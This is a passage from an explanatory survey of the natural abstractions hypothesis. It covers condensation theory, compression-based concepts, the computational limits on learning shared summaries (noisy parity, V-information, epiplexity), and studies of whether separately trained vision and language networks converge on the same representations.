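Suppose Alice and Bob each use at most ε bits more than the minimum on any set of questions. Unneeded detail and repetition then each take up at most ε bits. If you rerun the proof with Wentworth and Lorell's inequality, Bob's concept for a group of k variables leaves at most (2k − 1)ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.03 bits for a pair and 0.71 bits for a group of 36. Eisenstat's general theorem has the same two kinds of error term, but it lets you compare Alice's concept with a slightly larger collection of Bob's latents, in case Bob has put some of the information in a neighbouring latent.

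Errors as small as 0.01 bits are hard to achieve, because a single observation has to reveal nearly everything about the latents above it. Gillen and Chiang's main example has 36 points on a plane, in four clusters arranged in two groups. Their condensation has latents for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group, and a shape that all the clusters share. It scores much better than a model that generates each point from all the earlier ones, since using that model to predict a late point requires reading nearly everything. The condensation still isn't perfect, because one point reveals only roughly where its cluster's centre is.

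Carol's coin, whose bias is unknown, is worse. Suppose a notebook tagged with every flip records which of ten equal ranges the bias is in. A guest who asks about one flip has to read that notebook. Because a single flip reveals little about the bias, the excess is about 3 bits, for an answer that contains only 1 bit.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes a looser standard called *almost perfect condensation*. Under this standard, you must be able to recover a latent from any large enough set of variables in its group, instead of from any one variable. The standard also limits the size of the model and the dependence between latents. For example, the biases of a collection of dice can satisfy it if each observation is the sum of two rolls and enough observations involve each die.

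If the groups within each model differ from one another by enough variables, Alice's latents match Bob's one to one. Otherwise, each of Alice's latents depends only on a small set of Bob's, and vice versa. Eisenstat describes these results informally and says he would like better examples of where they apply.

A random walk shows how the weaker correspondence arises. Alice cuts the walk into two stretches, records the position at the cut, and keeps dividing each stretch the same way. Bob does the same but cuts in different places. None of Alice's records has to match one of Bob's, but you can estimate each of hers fairly well from a few of his. Eisenstat expects similar trouble with ordinary objects. You may not know a tree's rough shape until you have looked at the region around a particular branch, so it is hard to separate what you know about the tree from what you know about the branch.

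### A world with no perfect condensation

Demski points out that some worlds don't even come close to having a perfect condensation. We can get such a world by slightly changing the coin example. Let X₁ = a, X₂ = b, and X₃ record whether a and b match. Any two of these variables are independent, so you can't read the same latent from both. A perfect condensation would therefore need a separate latent for each variable. Reading all three would take 3 bits, but the variables together contain only 2 bits of information.

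You could instead record a in a notebook tagged 1 and 3, and b in a notebook tagged 2 and 3. Answering all three questions then requires reading 2 bits, which is the minimum, but answering only whether the coins match also requires reading 2 bits, even though the answer is just 1 bit. You could also record a and whether the coins match, then work out b, or record b and whether they match, then work out a. Each of these four arrangements requires reading one extra bit for exactly one set of questions.

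The best choice among them depends on how often guests ask each set of questions, which doesn't matter when a perfect condensation exists. The last three arrangements correspond to the three ways of factorising two coins into a pair of variables. Condensation therefore gives Alice and Bob no reason to agree on which facts are basic, even though they have the same variables and probabilities.

### Objections to condensation

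Demski mainly criticises the theory for ignoring how much computation is needed and for using a retrieval rule that seems artificial. If clerks could choose notebooks more intelligently, they could keep a separately compressed answer for every set of questions and fetch only that, so no notebook would hold a shared concept. Sharing would become worthwhile again if the theory penalised storage as well as retrieval, and Demski thinks a tradeoff between storage and retrieval might lead to a better theory.

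A reader of Demski's essay asked why condensation should give any hope that different AI systems have data structures in common. Demski replied that it gives some evidence, because the theory proves that they do under some conditions. The reader remained pessimistic about mathematical theories of this kind, arguing that their assumptions narrow the theorems in ways that are easy to misread, and that they don't help explain how much computation is needed. The almost perfect version partly addresses the first objection but not the second.

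Eisenstat told Demski that he finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests a universally correct way to represent the world. He prefers to look for what agents have in common without assuming that such a way exists. Demski observes that the mathematics doesn't reflect this difference, since it gives conditions under which one set of latents is correct up to translation.

That set is correct only for a particular list of variables. Demski suggests thinking of the variables as questions the agent is interested in. Eisenstat avoided the term "observable variables" because dividing experience into variables already imposes concepts on it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover two agents who start with different questions, just as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't cover agents who describe two particles by different coordinates.

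Kirchner ran into this problem when he calculated condensation scores for features inside small language models. The paper gives no algorithm for finding a good condensation, so he tested existing methods for extracting features, using word positions as the variables. On artificial data with known shared concepts, one method achieved 86% of the greatest possible saving. On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner suggests that ordinary text may still have shared concepts that aren't tied to word positions, and that grammatical units might be better variables. He also notes that he tested only the score, not Eisenstat's central claim that different good condensations agree.

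### Concepts as parts of a compressed experience

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, starts with everything the agent has experienced, written as one long string I, rather than with a list of questions. Hu measures the information in a string by its algorithmic complexity K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Two strings P₁ and P₂ count as concepts if a negligibly short program can recover any one of I, P₁ and P₂ from the other two. Hu calls this relation a *determination*. It ties concepts to experience, because neither concept can contain much information beyond what I and the other concept determine.

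A good split has little *excess information*:

Δ = K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I).

The excess is the information that the two parts duplicate, plus any information they contain that the experience doesn't. Now suppose a, b and c are random strings of a million bits each, and the agent's experience consists of all three. Splitting it into (a, b) and (b, c) gives an excess of a million bits, because both parts contain b. Splitting it into a and (b, c) gives practically no excess.

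But you could replace a with a string m that records where a and b match. You can recover a from m and b, and m shares no information with (b, c), so this split also has practically no excess. Low excess therefore rules out wasteful concepts but doesn't identify a unique set. The concepts in one low-excess set may not even translate individually into those in another, since m alone reveals nothing about a.

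Hu proves that the number of splits with an excess of at most L bits is at most 2^(L + O(log K(I))). This is because a program of about L bits can produce both parts of such a split from the experience, and the number of programs of that length is limited. However, the logarithmic term allows the number of splits to grow as a power of K(I), even when L is zero. For an experience of 3 million bits, the bound could be in the millions.

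Machine-learning researchers had already shown that one generally can't identify the "true" factors behind data without further assumptions. Hu responds by preferring the factors with the shortest descriptions. This helps when the descriptions differ a lot in length, but not much with a and m, because the instruction "compare a with b" adds only a few bits, which is too small a difference to matter in the theory.

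Putting the entire experience in P₁ and nothing in P₂ always leaves almost no excess. Hu acknowledges this and relies on the limits of real compressors to avoid it. An agent repeatedly takes a contested piece of experience, X, and assigns it to whichever part gives it the shorter description. Apart from some bookkeeping, this means comparing K(X | P₁) with K(X | P₂). No program can calculate K exactly, so the agent uses the length of the shortest description it has found so far. For text, this could be the number of bits a language model needs to encode a passage. With a very simple compressor, the procedure reduces to *k-means*, a standard method that assigns each data point to the cluster with the nearest centre.

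The resulting concepts depend on the compressor, and pieces can move from one concept to another when the agent finds a better compressor. Hu considers this an advantage because human concepts also change, as when astronomers stopped classifying Pluto as a planet.

Two agents can settle on the same split by sharing a hint, which Hu calls a *ground*. For example, if two agents watch a video of a cat, one can point to the cat in the first frame, and the other can use the same procedure to follow it through the rest. This works reliably only if the agents have the same procedure and the same computing budget. Hu proves that the hints for the two parts must together be at least as long as the excess information, up to a small error. Short hints can therefore pick out only low-excess splits, but a long enough hint can pick out any split, because it can contain the two parts themselves.

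### Levels that predict themselves

Fernando Rosas and colleagues choose levels of description by how they change over time. A coarse description V of a detailed system X is self-contained if, once you know V's past, learning the details of X's past doesn't help you predict V's future:

I(future of V; past of X | past of V) = 0.

For example, if you know a computer program's instructions and current data, knowing the voltage in each transistor won't normally improve your prediction of what it does next. A process's causal states also pass the test.

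Suppose three bits, a, b and c, each flip independently with a probability of 10% every hour. The bit a is self-contained, because its future doesn't depend on the other two. The statement "both a and b are 1" is not self-contained. If it is false now, it has a 9% chance of being true in an hour if exactly one of a and b is 1, but only a 1% chance if both are 0, so knowing the individual bits helps predict it.

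The self-containment test excludes some descriptions but, like the looser version that hydrodynamic variables pass, still allows too many. Whether a and b match is self-contained, because the answer changes with a probability of 18% whatever the bits are now. The pair (a, b) and the number of 1s among the three bits are also self-contained. If the bits flipped at different rates, the number of 1s would fail, because predicting how it changes would require knowing which bits were 1s, but whether a and b match would still pass. These descriptions don't all translate into one another, so the test can identify good candidates but can't single one out.

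You can narrow the list by adding the questions from condensation. If the agent wants to know X₁ = (a, b), X₂ = (b, c) and X₃ = (c, a) at each hour, the perfect condensation consists of a, b and c, all of which are self-contained. But the two tests can conflict. Suppose a fresh coin flip sets b every hour, and a takes the value that b had an hour earlier. At any given hour, the three bits are still independent and fair, so a is still a separate concept in the condensation. But you can't predict a's next value from its own past, only from b's current value, so the smallest self-contained level that includes a is now the pair (a, b).

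## Can a learner with limited data and computing power find the best summary?

A learner with limited data and computing power can't always find the best summary. Even when the data contain more than enough information to identify it, finding it can take more computation than any learner has. The theorems about natural latents and condensation don't cover this problem, because they concern agents that already know the probabilities and have chosen their latents.

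We can get different answers when we ask whether a best summary exists, whether the data are enough to identify it, and whether a learner can compute it in a reasonable time.

### A rule hidden among 100 bits

Suppose each example consists of 100 independent fair bits and a label. Only ten of the bits affect the label, and the learner doesn't know which. The label is the parity of those ten (1 if an odd number of them are 1s, and 0 otherwise), except that noise flips it 10% of the time.

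The 100 bits have a best summary for predicting the label, which is the parity of ten particular bits. This one bit matches the label 90% of the time and provides 0.531 bits of information about it, as much as all 100 bits together.

The learner can also identify the summary from the data. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten bits from 100, so identifying the right ten takes about 44 bits of information. Each noisy label provides at most 0.531 bits, so the learner needs at least 44/0.531 ≈ 83 examples. About 130 would nearly always be enough, because the right ten bits would match about 90% of the labels and no other ten would match as many.

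Computing the answer would be easy without noise. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each example then gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0:

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = label.

Slightly more than 100 examples are normally enough to solve for all the unknowns by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time. This takes about a million simple steps.

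With noise, about ten in every 100 equations are wrong, and a single wrong one usually makes the whole answer wrong. The learner can keep choosing 100 examples at random until all 100 are correct. Extra data can save a lot of computation by reducing the number of attempts this takes. With only 200 examples, the learner would need about 3 million attempts, and with 1,000, about 70,000. With an unlimited supply, each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so a laptop could find the answer quickly.

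The problem becomes difficult as it grows. In *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise*, Chen, Shu and Zhou (2024) handle larger cases by choosing a random subset of the bits, assuming it contains every bit that matters, and solving the smaller problem. The table gives rough figures for this method at 10% noise, when the learner has plenty of examples.

| Bits | Bits that matter | Minimum number of examples | Attempts at Gaussian elimination |
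|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 83 | 4 × 10⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 147 | 6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,500 | 6 × 10¹⁴⁷ |

Going from 100 bits to 1,000 less than doubles the minimum number of examples. But if the 100-bit problem took one second, the 1,000-bit problem would take about 480 years.

Other methods need different amounts of data and time, but none makes the problem easy. The method in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of bits n, but its running time still grows roughly as n^(0.8k), where k is the number of bits that matter. In *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning*, Bshouty and Haddad (2024) say it is an open problem whether any method runs in polynomial time (a fixed power of n) when k grows with n. They also prove that an efficient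 way to estimate k, even roughly, would give an efficient way to learn such parities for some growing k. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, although some cryptographic systems depend on it being hard.

Parity is difficult to learn partly because finding only some of the right bits doesn't help predict the label. The parity of nine of the right ten bits predicts the label no better than a coin flip. In the world of a thousand noisy copies, by contrast, a learner could start with one cell and improve its prediction by adding more.

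The summary is still easy to pass on. An agent that knew the right ten bits could name them in a 44-bit message, and the recipient could check them against a few dozen examples almost instantly. So two agents that would never find this concept separately could share it by communicating.

Redundancy would help too. If each example came with 100 copies of the label, each flipped independently 10% of the time, a majority vote would remove almost all the noise, and Gaussian elimination would then find the rule behind the labels. This is encouraging for Wentworth's theory, because natural latents have to be redundant, but redundant information isn't always easy to extract.

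### Information that an agent can't translate

Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a *one-way permutation*, a way of scrambling strings that is easy to compute and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. Multiplying two large prime numbers is similar, since it is much easier than finding the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography is based on the assumption that they do.

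Suppose one part of the world shows a random string x, and another shows its scrambled version f(x). Each string determines the other, so x is a natural latent with no mediation or redundancy error. If Alice stores x and Bob stores f(x), they have the same information, and the theorems guarantee that a translation exists in both directions. Alice can compute Bob's string by applying f, but Bob has no practical way to recover hers.

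With two independent strings, x and y, both agents may be unable to translate what they have stored into what the other has stored. If Alice stores x and f(y) while Bob stores f(x) and y, each would have to undo f to work out everything the other has stored.

Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that when people say two minds have the same abstractions, they usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy. Mutual information can't measure how easy a translation is, because it depends only on probabilities. Wentworth agreed completely. In 2023 he said his results had left out how agents represent abstractions, and that he had spent most of the previous month on this problem.

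A later reviewer of their essay added that the programme needs to draw more on learning theory, the study of how much data and computation a learner needs. The hypothesis is about what minds learn, so a theory of it should establish which abstractions they *can* learn. This seems right, because a summary that no agent can find won't become a shared concept, even if it satisfies the theorems.

Computational limits don't necessarily prevent learners from converging on the same summaries, though. If every realistic learner misses the same ones, they have fewer left to disagree about. A summary that only some learners can find is a greater threat to convergence.

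### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, adapt information theory to observers with limited abilities. They start with a set V of predictive models that the observer is able to use. The observer's uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average error that any model in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

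Here f[x](y) is the probability that the model f gives to y after seeing x. The *V-information* from X to Y is the amount by which seeing X reduces this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible model, this is ordinary mutual information. For an observer limited to linear predictions with a fixed, bell-shaped error, it amounts to the variance that a linear regression explains.

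Suppose an observer in the parity example can only base its prediction on a weighted sum of the 100 bits. Its V-information about the label is zero, because no single bit is correlated with the label. If someone computes the right parity and adds it as an input, the V-information rises to 0.531 bits. Computation can therefore create usable information, whereas processing data can never increase its mutual information with anything else. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message, which is much more useful after decryption even though its Shannon information is the same.

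V-information also depends on direction. If f is easy to compute but hard to invert, then for an observer limited to fast programs, x provides a lot of usable information about f(x), but f(x) provides almost none about x. We could therefore say that two agents share an abstraction in practice if each one's summary provides enough usable information to predict the other's. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses V-information to compare representations, and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain a lot of information about something but little that is usable.

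In one experiment, Xu and colleagues used 20-frame videos of two handwritten digits moving by fixed rules. Nothing random happens between frames, so every pair of frames has the same mutual information, and mutual information can't reveal their order. But the information that a particular neural network could use generally fell as the gap between frames grew, which was enough to recover the order of frames less than nine apart. In the Telephone theorem, only noise can make information disappear with distance, but the information a limited observer can use can fade even when the underlying process preserves everything.

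V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information when there are many variables. If the set of models V isn't too rich, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. A richer set can extract more information but needs more data for a reliable estimate. In simulations with up to 20 ten-dimensional variables, Xu and colleagues used V-information to work out which variables depended directly on which others. They made fewer mistakes than with three leading neural-network estimates of mutual information, and in one simulation about 100 samples were enough.

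Another experiment is less encouraging for convergence. Some methods try to make automated decisions fairer by training a representation that hides a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. Xu and colleagues found on three datasets that these methods hid the attribute from the type of neural network used in training, but other types could still recover it. The information an agent can use therefore depends on its architecture as well as its computing power.

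V-information also does not measure how hard it is to find a good model. If V contains every fast program, it includes the one that computes the parity of the right ten bits. The full 0.531 bits then count as usable, even if the observer would need centuries to find that program.

### Separating structure from randomness

A learner's remaining uncertainty doesn't reveal how much it has had to learn. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure the two separately. They consider every program P that can calculate the probability of a dataset X, and generate datasets of the same kind, within a time limit T. They choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

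P* = the program that minimises |P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)).

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's *epiplexity*, short for "epistemic complexity". The second term for that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures how random the data look to an observer with that time limit.

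A million fair coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any longer one could, but their time-bounded entropy is about a million bits. A string that just repeats 01 has very little of either. The output of a good pseudorandom generator can have very little ordinary entropy, because a short random seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that this output looks almost completely random to any observer limited to polynomial time, and that it has almost no epiplexity.

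Epiplexity can be estimated by training neural networks and tracking how their prediction error falls. The simpler method adds up how far the error is above its final level at each step of training. A more rigorous method measures how much information it takes to train a second network to imitate the first. The rigorous method is usually two to ten times slower. The simpler one typically gives an estimate several times higher, but the two mostly rank datasets similarly.

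They tested the idea on *cellular automata* like the Game of Life, but with a single row of cells, so each cell has only two neighbours. Each rule is a table with eight entries. A network was given a random row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row after 48 steps. It learned rule 15 almost immediately, because that rule produces simple repeating patterns. It made no progress on rule 30, whose output it could not distinguish from randomness. It kept improving slowly on rule 54 throughout training. Rule 54 therefore had by far the highest epiplexity, even though the three rules are equally short.

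The order of the data also mattered. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information in Shannon's sense, but the position-first version was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity, because the network had to infer moves that could have led to that position. After some further training, networks trained on the position-first version were better at judging which side was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles.

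Epiplexity has several limits as a theory of abstraction. It measures how much structure a learner finds but not what the structure is, so two learners could find equal amounts and have no concepts in common. Finzi and colleagues have proved very little about how large epiplexity can be. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they show that for some data it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is far slower than the growth they estimate for some natural data. They mention only as possible future work a version of sufficient statistics or the information bottleneck that takes computation into account.

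The formal definition doesn't count the computation needed to find the best program either. In the parity example, a program that lists the right ten bits is about 44 bits longer than one that treats the labels as coin flips, plus some fixed overhead for its other instructions. But it saves 0.531 bits per label, so its total description is shorter once there are somewhat more than 83 examples. It runs quickly, so it counts as the best program even for an observer that could never find it. The estimates from neural networks do count the computation used in training.

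### Different budgets, different structure

Agents with different computing budgets should often find different structure in the same data. In a second experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked out the rows in between. At low budgets, direct prediction was better and epiplexity rose with the budget. The direct networks were probably learning about gliders (small patterns that travel along the row) and what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly became better and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned the eight-entry rule and could apply it repeatedly.

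The learners with the most computing power therefore ended up with the simplest model, and had no need for the concept of a glider. Finzi and colleagues think this case is unusual. If it were typical, a much more powerful agent might not need most of our concepts. But simulating natural data from the basic laws of physics would probably take more computation than any physical observer could have, so Emmy, the agent inside her world, would still need high-level concepts like "chair" even if she became far more powerful.

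Memory imposes a separate limit. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof about learning the parity of an unknown subset of n bits, where the subset can be any size. A learner whose memory grows more slowly than n² needs exponentially many examples, even without noise. For 100 bits, Gaussian elimination stores about 100 equations of 101 bits each, or roughly 10,000 bits, to find a rule that fits in 100 bits and gives a one-bit summary. An agent could therefore have enough memory to store the best summary but too little to find it.

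Finzi and colleagues expect more computation to reveal more structure in most natural data. A learner with a larger budget can always run a smaller learner's model, so it could use the smaller learner's concepts if it had a reason to, but the smaller learner may be unable to find or use the larger one's. How much the two learners have in common depends on whether the extra structure refines the smaller learner's concepts or replaces them. In the example of the machine that grants wishes, one extra memory state made an agent store the blue code instead of the red one. Epiplexity can't distinguish refinement from replacement because it only counts bits. V-information could help by measuring how well a simple model can predict the smaller learner's summary from the larger one's.

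## Do separately trained neural networks arrive at the same representations?

Separately trained networks arrive at partly similar representations. Networks that take the same kind of input, such as text, often have closely matching representations. The representations of a network trained on pictures and one trained on text match mainly on broad categories. It is hard to tell how much of this similarity comes from the structure of the world, because most of the networks researchers compare have learned from similar human-made data.

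### Comparing two networks

A neural network represents each input as a vector, which is a list of numbers. You can't compare two networks' vectors directly. One network might use 768 numbers and the other 4,096, and even if the lengths match, the tenth number in one need not correspond to the tenth in the other. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how each network's vectors are arranged relative to one another.

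*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the study behind most of the current debate, uses a measure called *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* to compare two networks' representations. For each input, you list the k inputs that each network places closest to it, then find the share that appears on both lists. The score is the average share over all inputs.

For example, suppose two networks each place six pictures along a line:

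| | Cat | Dog | Wolf | Car | Bus | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Network B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 13 | 12 |

If k = 1, the two networks have the same nearest neighbour for the cat (the dog), the bus (the lorry) and the lorry (the bus), but not for the other three inputs, so the score is 0.5. If k = 2, each animal's nearest neighbours in both networks are the other two animals, and each vehicle's are the other two vehicles, so the score is 1. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs. Here that is 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2.

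Other measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) ranks all pairs of inputs by distance in each network and compares the two rankings. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) mainly compares the directions in which the inputs vary most.

These measures can disagree completely. Suppose one network arranges 1,100 pictures in 100 tight clusters of 11, and a second network has the same clusters in random new positions. Each picture has the same ten nearest neighbours in both networks, so the overlap for k = 10 is perfect, but their RSA similarity is almost zero because 99% of picture pairs come from different clusters. A third network has the clusters in the same positions as the first, but with the pictures shuffled within each cluster. Its RSA similarity to the first is nearly perfect, but the single nearest neighbour matches only about 10% of the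 time.

Rotating a network's representation doesn't change any of these measures. If one network stores a gear's speed and temperature as two separate numbers, and another stores their sum and difference (each divided by √2), the distances between gears are the same in both. So even a perfect score would establish only the weak kind of uniqueness (the same information, but perhaps different concepts). A low score doesn't show that the information differs, because stretching one of a network's numbers can change which inputs are neighbours while preserving the information.

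### The Platonic hypothesis

Researchers have been comparing networks in this way for about a decade. In a 2015 experiment described by Huh and colleagues, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another, with a simple adjustable layer in between. The combined network still worked well when one half had learned from photographs of objects and the other from photographs of places. Li and colleagues (2016) matched individual neurons across separately trained networks and found that some features, but not all, appeared reliably. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on group operations, which are generalised forms of addition, such as combining two rotations. The networks all used methods from one family, but the particular methods they learned varied between training runs.

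Huh and colleagues made the much broader claim that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who compared the things we perceive to shadows on the wall of a cave.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) first compared 78 vision networks with different designs, training goals and datasets. The networks that did well on more visual tasks had more similar representations, while those of the weaker networks varied more. The paper then compared vision networks with language models, giving the vision networks 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. For each picture, it found the 10 others that a vision network represented most similarly, and checked how many of their captions were also among the 10 that a language model represented as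 most similar to that picture's caption. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks.

The highest scores were about 0.16, meaning that on average only about 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours matched, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated networks. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

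"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why networks might converge on the same representation as they grow. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for just a few. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. In this world, a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time or were picked at random. The best representation f then satisfies

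f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b)) ) + a constant.

P(a,b) is the probability of observing a and b together, and the dot product on the left measures how similar their vectors are. For example, if dogs and leads each appear in 5% of observations, they would appear together 0.25% of the time by chance. If they actually appear together 1% of the time, the ratio is 4, and its logarithm is 2 bits.

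Suppose every event in the world produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do, so a network trained on the pictures learns the same similarities as one trained on the sentences.

The proof depends on this one-to-one match, which real pictures and captions don't have. A photograph of a dog has many possible captions, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues accept that representations can't converge fully when their inputs contain different information. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem, that networks trained on two kinds of data reach the same solution up to a rotation if both kinds depict one world and the training pairs in each connect the same states of that world.

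### How much of the agreement survives closer checks?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can appear more similar just because they are larger. If two networks each compute thousands of numbers for only 1,024 inputs, some patterns in one will match patterns in the other by chance. This inflates measures like CKA but hardly affects neighbour overlap. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. For example, two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, so the best pair may look fairly similar even if the networks have nothing in common.

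To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs to one network so that its pictures and captions no longer matched, then repeated the whole comparison many times. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded, and rescaled the real score:

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

Anything below the threshold counts as zero. A score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for example, becomes 0.17.

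Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 pictures. It reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations matched those of the vision models more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. The researchers therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

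In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question how similar the items in these neighbourhoods are. When there are only 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be only loosely similar to it. With millions to choose from, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as queries but greatly increased the number of possible neighbours.

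| Networks compared | Possible neighbours | Overlap, k = 10 | Overlap, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| Vision and language | 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of networks that took the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable if k grew with the collection so that it always covered the nearest 1%. But 1% of 15 million pictures is 150,000, and agreement at that scale is only about broad categories. In the six-picture example, both networks likewise separated animals from vehicles but often disagreed about the nearest animal.

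Koepke and colleagues tested whether captions leave out details that a vision network uses by generating captions of up to 500 words for pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language networks, but it levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that length, RSA between vision and language was only 51–58% of the level between two good vision networks. Language models from different developers ordered the pictures within a category almost identically, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Each kind of network therefore represents fine detail consistently, but the two kinds organise it differently.

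The natural abstractions hypothesis predicts that vision and language models will share concepts like "car", but it doesn't require them to agree about all this detail. The broad agreement that Koepke and colleagues found is consistent with that. Their result is a bigger problem for the Platonic hypothesis, which predicts that the whole representation will converge. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the evidence in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They rank measures of agreement from weak to strong, with neighbour overlap near the bottom and the convergence that Huh and colleagues claim at the top.

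The trend with ability is also less clear than it first seemed. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones fell below the trend Huh and colleagues reported, at least when they measured ability with tests of knowledge and reasoning. The trend partly continued when they used simpler measures of how well a model predicts text.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions explain some of this. The correlation between alignment and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after a language model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on a mathematics test didn't correlate significantly with alignment. These comparisons again used only 1,024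 pictures at a time, so they restore the trend for broad structure but not for fine detail.

Herbst and colleagues also compressed each network's vectors, keeping only the directions in which the inputs varied most, and found that about 100 dimensions contained most of the agreement between networks. The language models' full vectors had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions. This fits the idea of a small shared summary, although such a coarse test may miss finer agreement in the other dimensions.

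Neighbour overlap isn't a good measure of how well two networks can work together. With good captions, separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, higher than the two halves of CLIP, even though CLIP was trained on millions of captioned pictures to match pictures with their captions.

### Translating without a dictionary

A more demanding test is to translate one network's vectors into another's without any examples of matching vectors. This is like lining up two unlabelled maps by the shapes of their coastlines, which works only if both maps show the same coast and its shape is distinctive enough.

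Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a passage. They took a million passages for one network and a million different passages for another, then trained a translator called vec2vec on the two sets of vectors. Its training rewarded it for three things:

- Translated vectors should look like real ones to another network trained to spot the difference.
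- Translating a vector there and back should return the original.
- Distances between vectors should stay the same after translation.

Researchers tested the translator on new passages in batches of 8,192. For networks built on different base models, the correct vector was the closest match to the translation 82% to 100% of the time. Without translation, the success rate was zero.

This is the best evidence that separately trained language networks have much the same structure, because the translator could use only that similarity to match them. If one arrangement had been a random reshuffling of the other, there would have been no shared structure to match.

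The method has limits, though. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and chose the best result. It also needed a lot of data. In one test, the success rate fell from 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the networks to 1% with 10,000. On medical records, which were very unlike the training passages, the translators succeeded between 1% and 60% of the time for networks with different base models. Translation to or from CLIP's text vectors worked between 0% and 72% of the time. Jha and colleagues restrict their hypothesis to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input.

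Three of the networks were built on BERT, an older language model. Even without translation, a vector from one of these three was closest to its correct match in another at least 99% of the time. These networks probably inherited much of their coordinate system from BERT, so their agreement is weak evidence that different minds would converge.

### Do networks share individual concepts?

To test the strong kind of uniqueness, researchers have to compare the parts of different networks' representations. In 2023 Dravid and colleagues found what they called "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same visual patterns in a range of vision networks. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for concepts in combinations of neurons.

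A common tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each vector as a combination of a few of them. Many of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as adverbs of frequency like "often" and "sometimes". If a network's representation had a single correct division into concepts, you might hope this method would find it every time.

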